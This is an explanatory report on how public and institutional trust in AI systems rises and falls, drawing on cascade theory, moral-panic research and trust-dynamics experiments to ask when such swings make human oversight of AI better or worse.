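# How public and institutional trust in AI systems swings, and how that affects oversight

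## What trust, reliance and oversight mean, and how a swing can be measured

A person or an institution trusts an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they expect it to do what they need in a situation where failure would harm them. Trust matters to AI safety because it affects oversight, the work of checking, correcting, restricting or stopping a system. For example, a hospital that trusts a diagnostic tool reviews fewer of its readings, and a legislature that distrusts AI may restrict whole classes of systems. Either institution may misjudge the AI and may reverse its decision within months.

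Well before modern AI, engineers and psychologists who studied autopilots and factory controllers saw people trust automation both too much and too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that is still the usual starting point, describes some of the cases. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

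### Four terms and one example

A programmer uses a coding assistant, an AI tool that writes and edits software on request. Her trust is her expectation that the code will work, when a hidden bug could take her a weekend to fix. Her reliance is what she does with the code. If she puts it into the product, she relies on it, whatever she thinks of it. The assistant's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs and keeps to its task, for instance how often its code is correct and whether it leaves unrelated files alone. Calibration is the match between her trust or reliance and that trustworthiness. Overreliance means acting on the output more than its quality warrants, and under-reliance means rejecting or restricting the tool more than its quality warrants.

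Trust, reliance and trustworthiness each have their own causes, so any one of them can change while the other two do not, and calibration can change whenever one does. The vendor may replace the underlying model without the programmer noticing. A colleague's story about a deleted database may lower her trust in a tool that has not changed. A deadline may push her to accept code she would rather have read first. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour because workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill affect whether trust leads to reliance.

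Among programmers, reliance on AI tools has risen while trust in them has fallen. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share who use AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), which also gives a figure of 33% from another part of the results. Use is a coarse measure of reliance, but it is enough to show the direction of change.

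In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often. The interviews suggest one reason is that AI was easy to reach and students could ask it questions anonymously. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people instead report trusting an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about the technology or see a high risk in using it.

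There is limited evidence on how reliance changes after an AI error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed participants to AI errors. In that experiment, reliance fell by less than trust ratings did. One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is enough to reject the common assumption that a fall in reported trust proves people have begun to check more carefully.

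### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would object to talk of trusting AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Annette Baier's test, which says that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that breaks, for example, has not betrayed the person who relied on it. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones limited trust to things that have a will. Jones counted firms and government bodies among them, so even on this view people can trust or distrust an AI company and its regulator. Whether they can trust the product depends on whether it is an agent, and Jones left room for artificial agents.

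Those who defend speaking of "trust" in AI point out that people ordinarily talk this way. People say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, as Viehoff (2023) observes, and that they do not trust the robot vacuum to clean the flat. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People could still be mistaken in talking about AI this way, even if it comes naturally to them.

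*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) avoids the dispute by treating trust as a property of reliance. Roughly, when someone relies appropriately on a system, the less effort they spend monitoring it, the more they trust it. But if trust consists in less monitoring, nobody can ask whether a change in trust led to a change in monitoring. Here, therefore, trust means only the expectation, and monitoring is a separate behaviour that researchers can observe. Trust in this sense doesn't imply that the machine has goodwill or could betray anyone.

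### Whose trust, and which decision

"Trust in AI" also combines the trust of several parties who make different decisions. The programmer decides whether to read code before accepting it. A senior engineer who supervises her decides how many of the assistant's changes to review and when to overrule them. Their firm decides whether to buy the assistant, which systems it may touch and when to withdraw it. A government decides what companies must test and disclose, and which uses to forbid. The public acts indirectly, through votes, complaints, purchases and refusals, which the other parties may ignore.

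These attitudes do not rise and fall together. Lee and See report that a person's general trust does not seem to be reliably related to their trust in a specific partner, and that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on different things from their trust in the organisation. In a global survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted it more for healthcare than for managing staff. Developers' use of AI also varies by task. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who work with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. A poll about AI in general is therefore weak evidence of whether a senior engineer will rely on it for a particular task.

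### Swings and shifts

A swing is a large, fast change in trust, or in a decision that depends on trust, followed by a move back. A change that lasts is a shift. Nobody can tell a swing from a shift while the change is under way. Identifying a swing takes at least three measurements, close enough together to catch the move back. A yearly survey can miss a swing that begins in March and ends by September.

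A definition from political science can be used to measure swings in trust. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) studied American opinion on policy from 1935 to the late 1980s. They counted a "fluctuation" when opinion changed significantly in opposite directions at least twice within two years, or changed three or more times within four. A change had to reach 6 percentage points to count. Of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to test, 31 (18%) met the definition. Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objected that this single threshold ignored the true sample sizes of many surveys. The objection is sound because, with opinion near 50%, two random samples of 500 people need to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, but two samples of 1,500 need to differ by less than 4. Page and Shapiro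 therefore probably missed some small swings. They are less likely to have missed large ones, at least where surveys came close together. Their 18% describes opinion on policy and does not predict how often trust in a new technology will swing.

When public opinion shifts and then returns to its earlier level, the return does not show that the first shift was a mistake. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues find that opinion cycles around a fairly stable average on issues that divide the American parties. People want more government action, get it or think they have, and then want less. On the rights of women and of gay Americans, by contrast, opinion moved in one direction for decades. If support for regulating AI rises and then falls after a law passes, the public may have panicked and calmed down, or the law may have given people the regulation they wanted.

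A change in a survey's wording can look like a swing in trust. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) describes 87% of respondents as having some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the 2025 survey used a scale running from trust to distrust, while the 2026 survey offered conditional answers, and the 87% includes everyone who chose any of four of them. The largest group, 48%, trust the output when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. A programmer who leaned towards distrust in 2025 could have been counted in the 87% a year later without changing her view.

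### A yardstick for worse oversight

Judging whether a real swing made oversight worse requires a standard. Let x be the share of an AI system's decisions that an overseer checks, and let x* be the best share. Checking takes staff time and delays work, while skipping checks lets errors through. At x*, the burden of one more check would equal the harm it prevents. Let the loss in each period be the square of the gap x − x*, so a small misjudgement does little harm and doubling the gap quadruples the loss. Any smooth loss curve has roughly this shape near its lowest point.

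Average loss then splits into two parts:

average loss = (average gap)² + variance of the gap

The gap in each period is the average gap m plus a deviation d, so its square is m² + 2md + d². The deviations average to zero, so averaging the squares across periods removes the middle term and leaves m² plus the average of d², which is the variance.

Now let x* be 30% and compare four agencies, with gaps in percentage points.

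| Agency's practice | Average share checked | Average gap, squared | Variance of the gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always checks 20% | 20% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Alternates between 5% and 55% | 30% | 0 | 625 | 625 |
| Always checks 5% | 5% | 625 | 0 | 625 |

The alternating agency is 25 points off in every period, and its loss equals that of an agency that permanently neglects the job. An agency that is always somewhat too lax has a much smaller loss. An auditor who looked only at the alternating agency's long-run average would find nothing wrong, because that average is exactly right.

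Keeping the share of checking fixed is best only while x* is also fixed, and with AI x* changes. Improvements in a system can lower the share worth checking, and new abilities to do damage can raise it. Suppose x* is 30% in the first year, 10% in the second after an upgrade, and 50% in the third, when the system gets access to outside networks. An agency that stays at 30% has gaps of 0, 20 and −20, and an average loss of about 267. One that moves with x* has no loss, although its checking changes by 20 points and then by 40. One that always adopts last year's best share, starting from 30%, has gaps of 0, 20 and −40 and an average loss of about 667, so in this example following the evidence a year late is worse than ignoring it.

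A more general rule comes from expanding the variance:

variance of the gap = variance of x + variance of x* − 2 × covariance of x and x*

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. For a given average gap, varying the level of checking works better than holding it constant only if twice the covariance exceeds the variance of x. This means that the best share has to rise by more than half a point, on average, for each one-point rise in checking. Lee and See call the corresponding quality in trust "temporal specificity", which is high when a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. Some changes in trust therefore correctly track changes in the system, as when a programmer trusts her assistant less after an update has made it worse.

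The model is a simplification, in places a severe one. It counts how many decisions an agency checks, but not which ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following an AI's recommendations too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell the situations apart. The same distinction applies to checking, since an agency can review the right share of decisions, such as 30%, and still pick the wrong ones. Squaring the gap also treats too much checking as being as bad as too little, which is hard to justify for a system that could do grave harm. The model also leaves out the work of changing how much is checked, though an agency that goes from checking 5% of decisions to 55% has to find and train the reviewers.

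The main difficulty is that nobody observes x* directly. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that calibration requires someone who can judge which outputs are correct, and a benchmark that doesn't change. It gives the example of a hiker whose app correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes that path, finds no shelter from a storm and gets hurt. The app was right about the distance, but that does not show whether the hiker should have been looking for the shortest path. The paper accepts calibration for well-defined problems but rejects it as a general-purpose standard. Deciding how closely to watch a new kind of AI system is often not a well-defined problem, so x* will usually be an estimate that informed people dispute. It is still useful for sorting evidence, because it helps distinguish evidence that trust changed, evidence that checking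 changed, and evidence that checking moved away from what the system required.

Three questions follow. The first is how fast trust and the decisions based on it change. A failure tends to lower trust more than a success raises it, and alarm and enthusiasm can spread by imitation. The second is whether these changes make oversight worse or bring it closer to what the system requires. The third is which stabilising institutions keep oversight decisions steady when only the mood has changed. Stabilising institutions are bodies or rules that tie those decisions to evidence about a system.

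## Theories of how fear and enthusiasm spread

Trust in an AI system swings when many people or institutions change their minds at about the same time. Sometimes they have all seen the same evidence. In other cases they take their views partly from one another, which economists, legal scholars and sociologists have studied. Most of this work is older than today's AI and deals with subjects like hybrid corn, toxic waste and teenage gangs, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

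### When copying is rational

In an informational cascade, people copy earlier choices because the evidence from those choices outweighs what each of them privately knows. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a simple mathematical model of this. The decision-makers in the model could be, for example, hospitals that are each deciding whether to buy the same AI diagnostic tool.

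The tool is either worth buying or not, and at the start both are equally likely. The hospitals decide one after another. Each runs its own small trial, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. Hospitals keep their trial results private, but each can see which earlier hospitals bought the tool. A hospital that finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first hospital has only its own trial result, so it buys if the result is favourable and declines if not. The second hospital can work out the first one's result from its choice. It makes the same choice if its own trial agrees, and tosses a coin if its trial disagrees, because the two results then cancel out.

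Suppose the first two hospitals both bought the tool, and the third gets an unfavourable result. The third hospital knows that the first trial was favourable. The second probably was too, though it may have been unfavourable and the coin decided the purchase. The chance of two purchases in a row is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if the tool is good, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if it is bad. Multiplying these by the chance of the third hospital's unfavourable result, which is 0.3 if the tool is good and 0.7 if it is bad, gives 0.1785 and 0.1365. The probability that the tool is good is therefore 0.1785/(0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, so the third hospital should buy it despite the result of its own trial.

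The fourth hospital can work out that the third would have bought regardless of its own trial's result, so it learns nothing from that purchase. It is therefore in the same position as the third hospital and also buys, as does every later hospital. A thousand purchases may then rest on the results of two small trials.

The cascade can easily settle on the wrong choice. The first two hospitals both choose correctly 59.5% of the time and both choose wrongly 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, their results cancel out, and the process starts again with the third hospital. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong choice is therefore 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%. A hospital that ignored the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so the long line of hospitals does little better than one small trial. If 101 hospitals instead published their results and followed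 the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Cascades also start early. The chance that none has begun is 21% after two hospitals have decided, about 4% after four and under 1% after six. The model counts decisions rather than time, so how soon a cascade starts depends on how often someone decides. Six hospitals might take a year to make their purchases, while six people might choose an app within a minute.

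The same arithmetic applies to rushed bans. Several school districts might each ask a few of their own teachers before deciding whether to ban chatbots. If the first two announce bans, the third should ban chatbots even if its teachers found them useful. No district panics, and each makes the best use of the information it has, but together they make almost no use of what their teachers know.

The model treats wrong purchases and wrong bans alike, but in practice wrong bans are probably harder to discover. A hospital that wrongly buys a tool sees its errors in daily use, but a school district that wrongly bans a chatbot needs evidence from elsewhere to learn how it would have helped pupils. Wrong bans should therefore tend to last longer. An exception is a system whose failures are rare and very large, because its buyers may see nothing wrong for years.

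### Why one new fact can reverse a cascade

People who join a cascade add no information, even though their numbers make it look stronger. After the first two purchases, an observer with no trial result of their own should put the probability that the tool is good at about 75%, and that probability should still be about 75% after a thousand more purchases.

If a public report on the tool is then unfavourable, and is only as reliable as one hospital's trial, the probability that the tool is good falls from 75% to 57%. The next hospital will go by its own trial again, because an unfavourable result would lower the probability to 36%. If the next two hospitals both get unfavourable results and decline, every later hospital will decline too. Across all possible sequences, one such report reverses a mistaken cascade about 62% of the time and a correct one about 11% of the time. Bikhchandani and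 colleagues prove that even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private information can break a cascade.

A weak public report released before anyone has decided can make the first few choices less informative and leave some later people worse off. Once a cascade has begun, later choices carry no information for a report to reduce, so any report is useful. In a simulation with private signals that were right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth decision rose from 81% with no public reports to 86% with an average of one report per thousand decisions, and to 98% with ten.

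Behaviour can also reverse when the facts have stayed the same. In another example from the paper, private signals are right 90% of the time, and after 100 decisions there is a 5% chance that the better choice has changed. People know about this possibility but not whether the change has happened, so they start to pay attention to their own signals again, and some of those signals mislead them. The chance that behaviour reverses is more than 9.35%, nearly double the 5% chance that the better choice has changed. AI companies update their products often, so customers regularly have reason to wonder whether an earlier judgement still holds. If the model applies, some of the resulting changes in how much they check will not reflect any change in the share of decisions worth checking.

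It is harder to establish how often real swings come from cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a possible example from a New Mexico village, where 84 growers were offered a new hybrid corn. None grew it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This swing may not have needed a cascade, since each family could have independently planted the corn for its yield and given it up after eating it.

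Their evidence on tonsillectomy fits the model better. Surgeons removed tonsils from millions of children without support from controlled studies, and in the late 1960s and 1970s they did so six times as often in New England as in Sweden. Large local differences would be expected if doctors copied whichever colleagues happened to come first, but differences in training or payment could also produce them.

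Organisations also conform for reasons that the model does not include. A hospital may buy the same tool as its neighbours to keep its records compatible with theirs, or because a court would be less likely to blame it for following common practice. This kind of conformity gets harder to break as more hospitals join, whereas a cascade stays fragile. A group's response to contrary evidence is therefore a better indication of why its members agree than the agreement itself.

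### Repetition, reputation and two chemical scares

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on this shortcut to describe availability cascades, in which repeating a belief makes it seem more plausible, which leads people to keep repeating it. A vivid event usually sets off the process.

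Two motives keep it going. Some people know little about the danger and infer from what others say that it must be real. This informational motive works much as it does among the hospitals. Other people have doubts but pretend to agree, or keep quiet, to win approval or avoid blame. This reputational motive makes opinion look more united than it is, and the next person takes the apparent agreement as further evidence of the danger.

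Enthusiasm could spread in the same way. An executive who doubts that an AI project will pay off may say nothing while every competitor is announcing one, and colleagues may take the silence for support.

Kuran and Sunstein call those who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They may be activists, officials, journalists or companies, and their aims may be selfish or generous. For example, environmental groups that want tighter regulation draw attention to disasters such as Chernobyl, and companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards.

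The article's main case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began to report residents' health fears.

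In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read some of these reports. She went door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. By early August the state's health commissioner had declared an emergency, and President Carter soon declared another. The state, whose governor was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. About two months passed between Gibbs's first alarm and the relocation.

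Contrary evidence had little effect. In early 1980 the governor appointed a panel of experts, which endorsed none of the reports of serious health harm. In May the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Reviewers later judged the study to be flawed. Also in May, some residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein cite later studies that found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

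If people at Love Canal had only been learning from one another's choices, the expert panel should have broken the cascade. One possible reason it didn't is the reputational motive, since anyone who questioned the danger risked being accused of helping in a cover-up. Another is distrust, since a report can't change people's minds if they don't understand or believe it. The health department had earlier given residents test results that it didn't explain and they couldn't understand. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the Love Canal record, and they call for different remedies.

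The other case is Alar, a chemical growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from early results in rodents and estimated that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Demand for apples collapsed, and many schools stopped serving them. Growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months.

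The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000 and later lowered it to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the group's figure. Its first correction came too late to save the product, which the manufacturer withdrew from the American market that year. Kuran and Sunstein also mention a United Nations panel that thought even the lowest estimate was too high. They acknowledge in a footnote that two other writers considered the alarm scientifically sound.

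These cases show how a cascade could work, but not how often cascades lead to bad regulation, because Kuran and Sunstein chose them as seemingly clear examples of regulation without good evidence. A fair test would also need alarms that campaigners tried and failed to start, and alarms that proved correct. They acknowledge that public campaigns to raise alarm may bring social benefits, since these can overcome apathy and force debate on long-neglected problems. The EPA had been drafting a law on abandoned waste sites before Love Canal became national news, and the publicity helped to get it passed. Kuran and Sunstein's proposed reforms therefore aim to shield regulators from harmful cascades without stopping public campaigns.

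Their strongest complaint is that priorities were misplaced. By the figures they cite, smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year but received far less urgent attention than waste dumps. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by concentrating its checks on whichever failure television had covered.

### Moral panics

Sociologists have studied exaggerated public fears since the 1960s. Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) grew out of his doctoral thesis on the British reaction to the Mods and the Rockers, two youth groups that had scuffled at seaside resorts. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) describes the pattern Cohen found. The news media portray a group as a threat in exaggerated, stereotyped terms. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, recognised experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and the authorities look for ways to respond. The problem then fades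 from view or gets worse. After the seaside scuffles, Parliament strengthened a drugs law that was already in preparation and passed a law on criminal damage.

In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria for recognising a moral panic. The first is concern, which may show up in opinion polls, news coverage and lobbying. The second is hostility towards a group seen as an enemy of respectable society. The third is some consensus, within at least a sizeable part of society, that the threat is real and that this group is causing it. The fourth is disproportion, meaning that the concern exceeds what the actual harm justifies. The fifth is volatility, meaning that the panic erupts and subsides quickly.

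Panics can last from months to years. Critcher reports that Britain's first panic over mugging lasted 13 months, around 1973. In the United States, a campaign about missing children gained force after the murder of a boy in 1981, and campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing each year. Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984. Attention declined from 1985, as journalists attacked the inflated figures.

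Critcher lists several ways such episodes end. A newer, more dramatic problem may displace the old one in the news, a law may appear to settle the problem, control measures may reduce it, or critics may discredit the people who raised the alarm. If concern fell because controls worked, the alarm may have been justified.

The laws and agencies that a panic produces often outlast it. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, gives the example of recurring alarms about sex offenders, which left behind an extensive system of supervision and confinement. Public concern can therefore rise and fall while oversight changes permanently, and opinion polls alone would not be enough to detect the lasting change.

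Moral panic theory fits some fears about AI much better than others. Alarm about students who cheat with chatbots involves a group to blame and a sense that standards are slipping, while a hospital's worry that a diagnostic tool misses tumours involves neither. Garland distinguishes moral panics, which express disapproval of a moral threat, from fearful uncertainty about material hazards such as nuclear accidents, though he adds that one can turn into the other. The theory also explains little about enthusiasm, since it describes how people come to fear and condemn something.

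### Why each new technology starts the cycle again

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) uses a four-stage cycle to explain why societies repeat the same argument about novels, radio, and smartphones. First, people worry about what a new technology is doing to children and young people. Politicians then turn to researchers for answers. The researchers have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start almost from nothing and repeat the kinds of study done on the last technology. Finally, good evidence arrives too late to guide policy, public concern moves on to a newer technology, and the cycle begins again.

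According to an article about Orben's work in the online magazine Future, her own research had found only a tiny association between technology use and young people's well-being, about as large as the association with eating potatoes. This led her to ask how public fears and the evidence had come to differ so much.

Under this cycle, politicians may fail in two ways. They may act on thin, hurried research, or they may wait for studies until it is too late to make useful rules. Orben emphasises the delay, and complains that the cycle slows down the policies needed to make sure that technologies benefit society. According to a passage quoted in a blog post about her paper, evidence did not relieve society's concerns about the earlier technologies she examined, and people instead began to worry about a different one.

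Familiarity may help fears about a technology fade. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 paper, reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. It mentions that Socrates thought writing would make learners forgetful, a complaint hardly anyone makes now. If familiarity is the cause, fear should decline gradually as more people use a technology, and a single reassuring study should make little difference. Familiarity doesn't guarantee good judgement, though, because people also get used to real dangers.

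### Out of proportion to what?

Calling a reaction a moral panic or a harmful availability cascade implies that it is too large, so someone has to judge what size would have been right. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), argues that science cannot settle this. Garland describes a similar objection from Simon Watney, who wrote about the reaction to AIDS. Watney argued that a sociologist who calls a reaction excessive is only comparing it with their own picture of the problem.

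The objection is especially strong for AI. The estimates of the cancer risk from Alar differed by a factor of sixty even though scientists could test the chemical on rodents. Researchers have no comparable way to measure the chance that a future AI system will cause a catastrophe, and informed people disagree widely about it. Anyone who calls the fear of such a catastrophe disproportionate, or the present level of concern far too low, is taking a side in that disagreement.

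Garland replies by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Evidence can bring people close to agreement on the number of robberies, the amount of damage and sometimes the size of a risk. People can still dispute how wrong a kind of conduct is and how much anyone should mind. Some claims about AI can be checked against evidence in this way, such as how often a particular tool misses a tumour or how many accidents a driverless car has per mile.

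Swings can also be informative when nobody knows the true risk. Suppose the share of people who want to ban a system rises from 20% to 60% and falls back to 20% within a year, while the system and the evidence about it stay the same. The same evidence can't justify both levels, so opinion must have been badly calibrated at some point. The swing doesn't show when, and the public may have been too calm at 20% rather than too alarmed at 60%.

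Another objection is that people's judgements of risk are shaped by their views about how society ought to be organised. Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue this in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, and say it is true of experts as well as the public. They conclude that officials in a democracy should not simply dismiss popular fears as errors of reasoning. In *Fear of Democracy*, a longer article with two co-authors, they add that expert cost-benefit analysis separates the law from what ordinary people think a good society looks like. For example, someone may accept that software makes fewer mistakes than officials do when deciding welfare payments, but still oppose its use because they think a person in need ought to be able to talk to another person.

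Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that these cultural differences themselves result from limited reasoning. People fear things that are not very dangerous and neglect others that are, partly because they pick up their fears from those around them. Groups with different values can therefore end up with different beliefs about the same fact. This is a good reply where the dispute is about a fact, such as whether waste from a dump causes cancer, but it is much weaker for the welfare example, where the two sides may agree on every fact. *Fear of Democracy* concedes in turn that keeping contested values out of risk regulation may protect the law from a divisive kind of politics. It also describes designing procedures that are both rational and respectful of different values as a difficult, unfinished task.

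Critics also complain that "panic" is mainly a word for dismissing opponents. People rarely apply it to their own fears. Garland calls it "a negative label applied to those who engage in negative labelling" and thinks that sociologists seldom use it when they share the moral concern. He gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on exaggerated fears and set out to show that the fear of child pornography on the internet was also exaggerated. Jenkins found a substantial amount of it and tried to raise public concern instead. In 2023, the Center for Data Innovation used a supposedly predictable "panic cycle" to argue for pausing regulation aimed at generative AI.

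Defenders of the concept of moral panic accept that people misuse it. Critcher reports that, in 2002, Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic means someone has exaggerated the problem, not that the problem is unreal. In the scare over LSD, Goode finds stereotyping, sensational anecdotes and false claims. Researchers can document these without deciding how dangerous the drug was. Cohen also studied the opposite error, denial, in which people or governments fail to react to something terrible. A researcher who looks for both errors is less likely to use "panic" as an insult, although Garland notes that the field has no established term for a reaction that is about right.

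Earlier fears of technology passing is still not good evidence that fears of AI will pass too. Lists of past technology panics include only the fears that now look silly and leave out those that proved correct, such as fears about leaded petrol.

Changes in the media also give reason to expect fewer panics of the kind Cohen described. In the early 1960s, a few newspapers and broadcasters could give the impression that the whole country agreed. Garland argues that people attacked in the media can now answer back through their own experts and outlets, so many episodes that start as panics become lasting conflicts between groups. AI companies are far better placed to answer back than teenage Mods were. If AI follows this course, average trust may hardly change while the public splits into people who trust AI and people who distrust it.

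### What each theory predicts

The theories differ on how quickly opinion changes and what would reverse it, so dated records of opinions and decisions can help distinguish between them.

| Theory | Speed | What brings a reversal | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational cascade | Within the first few visible decisions | One credible public fact, or a suspicion that circumstances have changed | People who are free to change course ignore strong contrary evidence that they believe |
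| Availability cascade | Weeks or months after a vivid event, judging by Love Canal and Alar | Little or nothing, while disagreement remains costly | Anonymous opinions match public ones, or an expert rebuttal quickly ends the alarm |
| Moral panic | A sudden rise, then a decline within months or a few years | A newer problem, a law, effective controls or successful critics | Concern stays high for many years, or follows measured harm closely |
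| Orben's cycle | A new round with each new technology | The arrival of a newer technology to worry about | Concern falls when good research appears, with no newer technology to replace it |

An AI failure followed by a credible investigation that clears the system would help test these theories. If hospitals stopped buying the system only because other hospitals did, purchases should recover soon after the report. If managers who doubted the danger kept quiet for fear of blame, purchases should stay low even where managers say in anonymous surveys that they consider the system safe. If the decline was part of a moral panic, interest in the failure might disappear before the investigation ends, while new rules stay in force that few people still feel strongly about.

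Such a test must measure public statements, private opinions and decisions often enough to show which changed first. Polls usually measure only one of the three. The theories also assume that a single vivid failure can change what a person believes about a system, but give little detail about how large that change is or how long it lasts.

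## Experiments on how one person's trust moves after an AI system succeeds or fails

Laboratory experiments can measure how far a failure lowers one person's trust and how long the drop lasts. In a typical experiment, a participant does a series of tasks with an automated helper. After each task, they find out whether the helper was right and rate their trust in it. Most researchers used to ask for only one rating, at the end, which cannot show how trust rose or fell along the way.

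### A model with two running totals

Experiments in which people repeatedly rate their trust in an AI system have found that trust depends heavily on what it was a moment earlier. They have also found that a failure usually lowers trust by more than a success raises it, which psychologists call negativity bias. Trust also becomes more stable in these experiments as a person gains experience with the same system.

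*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an early experiment by Lee and Moray in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days, with pumps they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked properly, then fell sharply after each of two faults.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the three regularities into a short model. It keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts that

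trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. The starting values of α and β represent a person's attitude toward the system before using it. Researchers call this the Beta model because the formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a probability curve that runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a programmer starts using a coding assistant with α at 100 and β at 50, so her trust is 100/150, or 0.67. A success adds w_s to α and a failure adds w_f to β. Guo and Yang set these weights to 20 and 50 in an illustration. With those weights, her trust falls to 100/200, or 0.50, if the assistant's first piece of code fails, and rises to 120/170, or 0.71, if it works.

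After 45 successes and 5 failures, α is 1,000, β is 300 and her trust is 0.77. Another failure lowers it to 1,000/1,350, or 0.74. This is a drop of 3 points, compared with 17 for the same failure on the first day, because α and β are now much larger.

In the long run her starting attitude stops mattering. If the assistant succeeds with probability r, each task adds r × w_s to α and (1 − r) × w_f to β on average, so trust approaches

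r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, this is 18/(18 + 5), or about 0.78. If she reads the trust scale as the chance that the next piece of code will work, she will underestimate the assistant by 12 percentage points however long she uses it. If successes and failures had equal weight, her trust would settle at 0.90.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had spent about an hour watching for threats with the help of four simulated drones. The model learned from other participants' trust ratings, each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. It predicted the rest with a typical error of 7 points on a 100-point scale. Two older models had typical errors of 10 and 14 points, but Guo and Yang ran them without some of the inputs those models were designed to use.

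### When negativity bias is reasonable

A person can reason correctly and still lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success. In the Beta model, if someone gives successes and failures equal weight and their trust has settled at 0.90, one failure lowers it nine times as much as one success raises it. Failures are rare in a system this reliable, so each one is more informative. A sharp drop after a mistake is therefore weak evidence of bias. Trust that stays below the system's reliability after long experience would be better evidence, but trust ratings may not reveal it, because someone who gives a rating of 78 out of 100 does not necessarily expect 78 successes in 100 tries.

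Yang and colleagues found a clearer sign of faulty judgement. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then made a final choice. The aid's failures again changed trust more than its successes did. A wrong recommendation also reduced trust in the aid more when the participant's final answer was wrong than when it was right, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

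If this carries over to real work, reviewers who catch a system's errors will lose less trust in it than reviewers who let the errors through. Careful checking could then make a poor system look better than it is and lead reviewers to check it less.

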